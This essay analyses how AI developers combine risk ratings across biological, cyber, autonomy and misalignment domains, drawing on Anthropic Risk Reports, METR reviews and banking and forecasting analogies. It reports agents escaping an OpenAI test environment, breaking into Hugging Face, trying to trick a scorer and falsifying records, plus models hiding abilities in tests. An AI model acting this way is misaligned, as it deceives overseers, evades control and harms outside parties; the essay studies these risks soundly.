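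A clean result from another team slightly raises the estimated biological risk. Suppose the cyber team starts from the same 30%, runs an equally good test of an unrelated skill, and the model fails that too. A model that hides its abilities always fails both tests, while an honest one might have passed either, so the second failure raises the chance that the model is hiding something from about 7% to 9%. This raises the chance of the dangerous biological ability from 4.0% to 4.7%. The effect is small, but most readers would expect a second reassuring result to lower the figure.

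Astra underperformed without being detected when its testers asked it to. This shows that a model can have the ability to underperform undetected, but not that it is inclined to, and the calculation depends on both.

Findings in one domain have already changed the rating in another. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In one set of tests in late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with the usual safeguards removed and internet access granted. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution. It kept its rating for new biological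 weapons at "low", with substantial uncertainty. That may be right, since a model that hacks recklessly doesn't necessarily hide its abilities. But Anthropic is now less sure how its models behave, so it should ask every team whether its figures depend on the same expectations about their behavior.

### What a 5% doubt does to Models A and B

Suppose all four of Model A's figures assume that the model did not hide its abilities. There is a 5% chance that this is false, and if it is, the annual risk in each domain is 2%. The risk in each domain becomes

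0.95 × 0.09% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.19%.

To calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, we also suppose that the domains are independent once we know whether the assumption holds. The chance is 0.36% if the assumption is true and about 7.8% if it is false, for a weighted average of about 0.73%. The table applies the same doubt to Model B.

| Annual probability | Model A as given | Model A with the doubt | Model B as given | Model B with the doubt |
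|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological catastrophe | 0.09% | 0.19% | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| Catastrophe in each other domain | 0.09% | 0.19% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| At least one catastrophe | 0.36% | 0.73% | 0.15% | 0.53% |
| Two or more in the same year | 1 in 206,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 8,500 |

Model A was under the 0.1% ceiling in every domain, but both it and Model B are now over it in every domain. Model A exceeds the ceiling once the chance that the assumption is false rises above about 0.5%, which is much less than 5%. The 2% is also an invented figure, and arguably a high one, because a hidden ability does no harm until somebody uses it. Replacing that 2% with 0.5% would still leave Model A over the ceiling, at 0.11%.

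The doubt also makes the two models' risks more similar. Model A is now 1.4 times as likely as Model B to cause some catastrophe, down from about 2.4 times, because most of the risk from either model comes from the possibility that the tests were misleading. A company in this position would learn more by checking the shared assumption than by refining its estimate of cyber risk.

If each team had included the doubt in its own figure, adding up the four figures would give 0.74%, which is almost exactly right. The total is wrong when every team leaves it to the misalignment team to account for the doubt. Even with corrected figures, adding wouldn't show how often catastrophes coincide. If the company treated the four corrected figures as independent, it would put the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year at about 1 in 49,000, when it is really 1 in 8,200.

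### Which domain the Hugging Face attack belongs to

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, used a flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without anyone asking them to, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

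The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents did so even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

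This event could be placed in any of three domains. The agents found and used unknown software flaws, which is cyber capability. They worked for days and divided up the labour with nobody directing them, which is autonomy. In its shorter summary, OpenAI also describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Without the hacking skills the agents could not have got out, without the persistence they would probably have given up, and without the willingness to cheat they would have reported that the tasks were impossible.

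The invented example assigns each catastrophe to the domain where it starts. The Hugging Face attack would therefore count under misalignment, because the agents were looking for a way to cheat before they broke in. This method allows the domain figures to be added together, but oddly, the misalignment figure would have to rise if OpenAI made the next model better at hacking without changing its aims.

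An event like this may also fall outside every domain. thezvi points out that Anthropic's account of misalignment concentrates on intentional harm, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of the agents pursuing other goals. A cyber team that studies human attackers wouldn't find a human attacker here. Each team could reasonably believe that the event was another team's responsibility.

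On 27 June an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were passing messages through the internal service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It closed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents got out by another route the next day. OpenAI concludes that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that people may miss if they assess each weakness separately, and that controls need to be independent of one another. The same reasoning applies to risk domains, though OpenAI draws its lessons for security and for alignment in separate chapters.

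The incident gives mixed evidence on covert capabilities. Agents researched ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, and that the models wrote quite openly about the deception in their reasoning. So these models were willing to deceive the scorer but made little effort to hide it from people. They were running without the instructions and checks that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

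### Fault trees, beta factors and joint scenarios

Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook the dependence between events. Other industries represent this dependence in several ways, each requiring different information.

A fault tree, one of the methods they propose adapting to AI, begins with a harm and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with "or" if any one is enough and with "and" if all are necessary. An attack like the one on Hugging Face requires that the models can get out, that they are prone to going beyond their task, and that nobody stops them in time. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the chance of an attack is 1%, and halving any one of the probabilities halves that chance. The company can therefore look for the condition that is easiest to remove, without having to decide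 which domain the attack belongs to.

A fault tree can account for dependence between the domains if the analyst is careful. A theft of model weights would appear in the branches for all four domains, and she has to treat it as the same event each time. She also has to estimate how likely each condition is given the others. If models that go beyond their task also falsify their records, the chance that nobody stops them might be 40% instead of 10%, which would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 4%. Fault trees are less suited to feedback, such as when a model weakens its monitors and then uses the extra freedom to weaken them further.

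Nuclear engineers use the beta-factor method for backup equipment that may fail together. Beta is the share of a part's failures whose cause also disables its counterparts. Suppose each of two emergency generators fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If beta is 10%, both fail about once in 925 attempts, nearly 11 times as often.

With a beta of 10%, the chance that Model A causes all four catastrophes in the same year is about 1 in 11,000, compared with 1 in 1.5 trillion if the domains are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls slightly, from 0.36% to 0.33%, because more of them coincide. The method fails for Model B because a tenth of its biological risk is 0.012%, which is more than its entire cyber risk, so a cause that always triggers catastrophes in all four domains could not account for that share. The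 method suits nearly identical parts, and engineers can estimate beta from records of past failures at many plants, but the four AI risk domains are not nearly identical and AI developers have no such records.

A joint stress scenario needs less data. Bank regulators describe one recession in detail and have every bank work out what it would lose. An AI company could tell all four teams to assume that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights in March, and ask each for the chance of a catastrophe within a year. If the biologists answer 4%, and the company puts the chance of such a theft at 1% a year, theft adds 0.04 percentage points to the annual biological risk. That is nearly half of Model A's 0.09%. If the biologists had left theft to the security team, they would learn how much their figure had missed. The calculation with a 5% doubt is the same type of scenario, but it assumes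 that the tests were misleading.

| Method | What the company must supply | What it can represent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The causes of each harm, how they combine, and how likely each is given the others | Common causes, failed safeguards, cascades without feedback | Omits any cause that nobody listed |
| Beta factor | The share of each risk that comes from common causes | Catastrophes that coincide | Assumes similar risks and gives no direction |
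| Joint scenario | One detailed story and an estimate from each team | Any kind of dependence, within that story | Gives no total unless the story has a probability |

The insurers' square-root formula needs even less input, only one correlation for each pair of domains, but a correlation can't represent a cascade because it has no direction. The correlation of cyber with autonomy is by definition the same as that of autonomy with cyber.

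The correlation between two risks does not show how much preventing one would reduce the other. Suppose a serious break-in by a model and unauthorised operation by that model each have a 1% chance in a given year, with a 0.5% chance of both happening. The correlation is about 0.49, whatever links the two events. If the break-in lets the model operate without permission, preventing every break-in lowers the chance of unauthorised operation to about 0.5%. If instead a thief who steals the weights causes both events, preventing break-ins by the model leaves that chance at 1%, and the company would have done better to spend the money on protecting the weights.

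## Overall judgments reached by deliberation

In deliberation, assessors weigh the findings from all four domains together and give reasons for their overall judgment, without a fixed formula. Having read all four assessments, they can notice that a break-in led to an escape and allow for that connection, which a correlation cannot capture. They may also decide that a finding matters more this year than last, or that one team's evidence is too weak to count for much.

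Committees could read the figures for models A and B correctly and still reach different decisions. One committee might withhold B because it exceeds its ceiling in the domain where a catastrophe would kill a million people. Another might withhold A because A is more than twice as likely to cause some catastrophe. A third might release neither until testers had checked whether the models hide their abilities. All three decisions are consistent with the figures, so if a committee doesn't disclose its reasons, outsiders have to take its decision on trust.

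### Two sentences on page 91

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain some of the most detailed reasoning of this kind published by any developer. The February 2026 edition covers four threats in more than 70 pages and rates each in words. The August ratings below are based on the accounts by thezvi, Axios and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
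| Sabotage by models (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating revised to low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Unchanged |

Section 6.3 of the February edition combines the ratings in two sentences. In the first, Anthropic finds the risks low for each priority threat, but adds "acceleration dynamics" as a caveat that is hard to analyse. In the second, it concludes that its development and deployment of AI so far pass "a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. Neither sentence gives the combined size of the four risks, although the policy requires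 an overall risk assessment.

The caveat about acceleration is that Anthropic's progress may speed up the whole industry, for instance when competitors train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation). On page 91, Anthropic calls such effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings, but the executive summary on page 11 repeats the conclusion without them, which makes it seem firmer.

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

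1. The risk from each of the four priority threats is low.
2. No threat outside the four adds much.
3. Four low risks make a low total.
4. Staying at the frontier lets Anthropic do good that it could not do otherwise.
5. That good outweighs the total risk, including any harm from speeding up the industry.

Anthropic argues at length that each risk is low and that its position lets it do good, but it provides little of the support needed for the rest of its argument.

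### Whether four low risks make a low total

Model A shows how inferring "the total is low" from "each is low" can fail. It scores 2 in every domain, but its total probability of 0.36% a year would score 3. The inference works only if the separate risks are well below the top of their level, which readers can't check without knowing where that level ends. thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the resulting conclusion "kind of vibey".

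The inference was fairly sound in February, because Anthropic rated three of the four risks very low. If "very low" means at least ten times smaller than "low", those three together add at most 30% to the largest risk, new biological weapons. But most of the total then comes from the one rating that Anthropic marked as substantially uncertain. Anthropic's later range for that threat goes up to 1 in 50 per decade, so "low" can cover a wide range of risk. Once the other ratings also rise to "low", the total could be up to four times the largest risk.

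A larger total risk could still pass the cost-benefit test if the benefit were large enough, so applying the test requires some idea of both. Anthropic describes three kinds of benefit: putting extra effort into especially useful applications, developing safety practices that other companies can copy, and informing the public and lawmakers about AI. Its examples include nonprofit discounts of 70–75% and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It doesn't estimate what any of this is worth, and says only that the discussion of benefits may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise.

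That is a reasonable way to save effort if the risk is tiny, because almost any benefit would then be enough. But a risk can pass every ceiling without being tiny. Model A causes 1,004 expected deaths a year, and at $10 million per death its developer would have to show benefits worth about $10 billion a year, of which discounts for charities would provide only a small part.

Anthropic counts only the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole. For a fair comparison, it should also count only the difference it makes to risk, including the effect of any speeding-up of its competitors. Acceleration is then one of the main harms to weigh against the benefits, so it is odd that the summary leaves it out. A defender of Anthropic can reply that its influence also makes competitors safer, since they may adopt its safeguards. If that effect is large, the company's net contribution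 to risk could even be negative. Nobody has measured either effect, so the verdict depends on how much weight the two executives who approve the Risk Report give to each.

### How the ratings moved

Anthropic's rating for misalignment has a longer history than the others. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Mythos Preview kept the label "very low" even though it judged the risk higher than for earlier models. The August edition raised the rating to "low", and in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave the same rating.

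Anthropic raised its overall risk rating in August because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, even though it thought its own arguments still supported "very low". The incidents are imperfect evidence about ordinary use, because the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A fixed rule would have kept the old rating until somebody changed an input, but people could see that their surprise was evidence that they understood the models less well than they had thought.

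thezvi agrees with the increase but finds the reasoning behind it muddled. One of the claims in Anthropic's argument is that the risk from engineered misalignment, which somebody trains into a model on purpose, is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the risk from misalignment as a whole could never have been "very low" if that claim is right. He would lean towards "medium" himself. This kind of slip is easy to make when the parts and the whole are both in words, and an editor who replaced each word with a rough number would have caught it.

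The argument on misalignment is explicit enough to criticise in this way, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong essay, points out that Anthropic's chapters on automated research and on weapons are less formalised. The overall judgment therefore has to combine one structured argument with others that are harder for readers to analyse.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low", apparently without knowing that its contractors were working with the biological filters off. After discovering the gap, it retroactively raised the February rating to "low". Weighing the evidence more carefully would not have prevented the error, because the assessment relied on a false premise about how the filters were running.

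It's harder to say whether the rating for automated research changed. The February table rated the risk "very low", but in September Anthropic wrote that it "continue[s]" to assess it as "low". Either the rating rose in between, or the company was using "low" to include "very low", as it had in February's overall conclusion. The evidence for the rating has also weakened. Axios quotes a statement in the August edition that Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". On one newer test, in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. According to thezvi, the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, a gap that the rating alone doesn't show.

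The statement "risks are low for each of our priority threat models" stays true through all these changes because no rating rises above "low". If a company words its overall verdict this way, the total risk could increase severalfold without the company having to change the sentence.

### The domain without a rating

Cyber has no rating in either edition, and Anthropic's policy sets no capability threshold for it. According to an appendix to the February edition, the company chooses its priority threats by looking for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI in creating the risk, and scenarios that hold up when compared with history. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would come with little warning. The appendix mentions cyberattacks only among the other problems that Anthropic's researchers monitor.

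Cyber might fall short of these criteria because cyberattacks, though common, have never killed people on the scale of a pandemic. The invented example partly supports this reasoning, since leaving cyber out of Model A's expected harm removes only 4.5 of 1,004 deaths. But it also lowers the total probability of a catastrophe by a quarter, from 0.36% to 0.27%, so whether the omission matters depends on whether the verdict is supposed to measure expected harm or the probability of a catastrophe.

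Anthropic keeps the list short mainly because it thinks it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin". This is a sensible way to decide where to work, but a weak reason to leave a risk out of an estimate of total risk.

Cyber risk has influenced Anthropic's decisions even though it has no rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company held Mythos 5 back from general release because of the model's hacking ability until safeguards for a public version were ready. The same blogger says cyber drove more of the changes in the August edition than anything else. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and it chose filters for Fable 5.1 that it knew would block some harmless work.

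Some of the cyber evidence affects the ratings through the chapter on misalignment, but that chapter is about the unusual form of cyber risk, in which models act on their own initiative. None of the four ratings covers the ordinary form, such as a criminal using an obedient model to attack a hospital, so the overall verdict leaves it out.

### An outside check on one chapter

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how an outsider can examine a verdict reached by deliberation. It covers only the February edition's chapter on automated research, for which Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material. The review examines a survey that provided much of Anthropic's case, in which 16 of the company's own staff were asked how far its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do their work.

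METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the argument's focus on whether Anthropic's model could fully automate research, because AI might speed research up dangerously well before that point.

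METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had only had the published evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. So the rating may have been right even though the reasons for it were inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether the rating looked plausible would have missed that weakness, and the same method could produce a wrong rating for a more capable model.

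METR reviewed the earlier pilot report more favorably. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not have revealed, but METR considered this unlikely and not a source of significant risk. Because METR was reviewing a single threat, it could say how much its disagreement changed its confidence in the conclusion. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's overall conclusion would have read the same even if METR's criticism had raised the rating for automated research to "low".

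### Bank examiners who do not average

Bank supervisors have reached overall judgments by deliberation for decades. American examiners use the CAMELS system, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk. They rate each component from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The instructions, which the agencies last revised thoroughly in 1996, forbid examiners from calculating the composite as an arithmetic average of the component ratings. Examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, and they give special consideration to management.

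Examiners' discretion is limited, though. A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 should have none worse than 4. A bank with a 4 for management and a 1 for everything else has an average of 1.5, but under these limits its composite should generally be no better than 3. The examiner can give a worse composite but has to explain it. An AI company could adopt similar limits and still deliberate. For example, it might decide that no model with a 4 in any domain may have an overall rating better than 3.

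Judgement makes CAMELS flexible, but it also makes ratings depend on the examiner. Under American law, federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare their ratings, since any difference can't be due to one group visiting worse banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both groups used the same scale and instructions. AI developers don't share a scale, so there is no reason to expect "low" from one company to mean the same as "low" from another.

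Deliberation can also be slow. Michael Barr reviewed the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, and found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not acted on them forcefully enough. He called the approach "too deliberative", with staff gathering more evidence until everybody agreed, and wanted examiners to act on their judgement sooner. His successor, Michelle Bowman, instead wanted less to depend on examiners' judgement. In 2025 she called for reform of the CAMELS bank ratings and criticised the management rating as too subjective.

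The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tries to limit its supervisors' discretion with a method it calls "constrained judgment". For individual risks, such as the risk that borrowers don't repay, a formula first turns the bank's data into a score from 1 (best) to 4. Supervisors may then improve that score by one level or worsen it by two, but they have to justify the change. They also use judgment, rather than an average, to combine the main parts of the assessment into an overall score.

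Suppose an AI company applied the ECB's limits to its overall verdict, starting from the worst-domain rule. Model A starts at 2 and could end anywhere from 1 to 4. Model B starts at 3 and could end at 2, 3 or 4. With only four levels per model, these limits rule out just one of the eight possible results. Allowing one level in either direction would rule out two. The limits would rule out a larger share of results on a finer scale, and the ECB itself adds intermediate grades.

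The requirement to explain a departure is more useful than the limits. It lets a reviewer collect every case in which people overrode the formula and check whether they did so mostly to excuse models the company wanted to sell. Anthropic's August rating for misalignment would count in the company's favour, because it raised the rating one level above the "very low" that its argument supported and gave a reason. If a company publishes only its final ratings, reviewers can't tell whether its judgement usually raises or lowers them.

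### Formulas against experts

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting the same thing, such as a diagnosis, a student's grades or whether a prisoner would reoffend. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better in 63 studies, experts did clearly better in 8, and the other 65 were roughly tied. The experts' experience and training made little difference to the comparison, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

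Formulas can predict better than people partly because they give the same answer every time they get the same facts, while people's judgments vary. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models*, Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that a formula's weights need not be optimal for this to work. In one of his examples, people predicted students' average grades from ten pieces of information, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the same information with equal weights achieved 0.60. This seems to favour the weighted scores that an AI company could calculate in a minute.

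But all these studies had a record of what happened afterwards, which AI assessors lack. Researchers knew the students' grades, so they could choose information that predicts grades and check which method came closer. An AI company can put equal weights on its four ratings, but it has no evidence that the ratings predict anything. Part of the question is also about values, such as how bad it would be to lose control of human institutions, and on that a formula can't be more accurate than its authors.

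The experts in these studies were also mostly individuals making routine predictions. Paul Meehl, who started the debate in 1954, accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Experts tend to see such exceptions too often, which is why overruling the formula usually makes predictions worse. For AI models, though, unusual facts are not so rare. A model breaking out of its test environment for the first time may well justify overruling the formula, but assessors have no long series of ordinary cases from which to learn how often they overreact.

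The evidence applies best to the small questions within an assessment that get answered. For example, a company learns within weeks whether a new model solves a given hacking challenge or whether a filter stops a given attack. It could check whether its experts or a simple formula predict these results better, and give more weight to whichever is more accurate. It could also show the same findings to two panels that don't talk to each other. If the panels reach different verdicts, the company learns how much its verdict depends on the choice of panel, even if it doesn't know which verdict is right.

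### Groups that ranked unlike hazards

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for comparing risks that differ in kind, described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001). To test it, they invented a middle school and wrote summary sheets on 22 risks to its pupils, including lightning, food poisoning and school bus crashes. Each sheet covered the same attributes, such as expected deaths and injuries, how uncertain the estimates were, and how well people understood the hazard.

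A second paper in the series tested the method on 218 professional risk managers, who ranked the risks in two ways. For the holistic ranking, they read the sheets and put the risks in order. For the other, they said how much each characteristic mattered to them, and the researchers calculated a ranking from their answers. The managers did this alone and in groups, and could revise their own rankings after discussion.

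The two rankings agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups. Participants were satisfied with the process, and different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which characteristics mattered most. So a board that can't agree on weights may still agree on an order. Agreement was lower for one set of risks, which the researchers labelled "high-variance".

These results show that careful people can rank unlike hazards consistently, but not that their rankings were correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when everybody has read the same sheet, since a mistake in the sheet on food poisoning would have misled all the groups in the same direction. The school's risks were also better documented than AI risks are. Accident statistics exist for buses and lightning, while the sheets for the four AI domains would consist largely of the disputed estimates themselves.

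In *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning*, Lundberg and Willis (2016) worked with the research organisation RAND to compare ten hazards using this method, some of them closer to the risks from AI. The ten included pandemic influenza, a nuclear detonation and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The National Research Council had recommended this sort of side-by-side comparison. The method only ranks risks, so a company that used it on its four domains still wouldn't know whether the four together are acceptable.

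The most direct evidence on unprecedented risks is less encouraging. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) brought together 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, and most of the others were experts on particular threats. Over several months in 2022, the participants estimated the risks from AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war and other causes. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, and had incentives to persuade one another.

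| Median estimate for the period up to 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The discussion hardly narrowed these gaps. The two groups ended up about a factor of eight apart on AI, after far more argument than a company's executives are likely to have before a release. So who sits on a committee can matter more than how well they discuss the question. A company that reports a single agreed verdict on such a question should also report how far apart the committee's members were before they agreed.

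### Scoring the parts before the whole

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) proposed a procedure for decisions of this kind in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They call it the mediating assessments protocol. Their worry is that people form an overall impression early and then read every later finding in its light. An executive who already likes a model will find reasons to think its biology results harmless. The protocol delays the overall impression until the separate assessments are finished. For an AI release it would run roughly like this:

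1. Before seeing any results, the decision-makers list the assessments they will need, such as the four risk domains and the benefits.
2. A separate team makes each assessment from the facts, as independently of the others as possible, and gives it a score.
3. The decision-makers discuss the assessments one at a time, and don't yet talk about the release.
4. Each of them writes down an overall judgement privately.
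5. They compare these judgements, discuss the differences and decide, using intuition if they wish, but with all the scores in front of them.

Kahneman had tried a simple version as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted very little. He made them score six traits separately, using factual questions, and only then close their eyes, imagine how good a soldier the recruit would be, and give an overall score. The sum of the six trait scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews. To his surprise, the intuitive overall score did just as well as the sum.

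Later research on job interviews points the same way. In a 2022 review of the evidence, Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers, have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony rely largely on this comparison between choosing a strategy and choosing an employee, and there is much less evidence on the protocol itself. Employers also learn within a year or two whether they hired well. The protection against letting a first impression influence every other judgment still carries over to AI, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the right answer.

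If the teams work separately, none of them will notice that another relies on the same assumption, such as that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. A company could fix this by adding to the initial list an assessment of which assumptions several teams share and how each score would change if those assumptions were false. Someone outside the four teams would have to write this assessment.

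Anthropic already carries out much of the procedure. It assesses the threats in separate chapters, from a list it fixed beforehand, and collects internal criticism before the executives decide. It hasn't published a detailed account of the last step, from the chapters to the verdict. Two companies that followed the whole protocol might still disagree about Models A and B. But each would have a dated record of its domain scores from before anyone argued for a release, so a reviewer could see whether the scores changed afterward.
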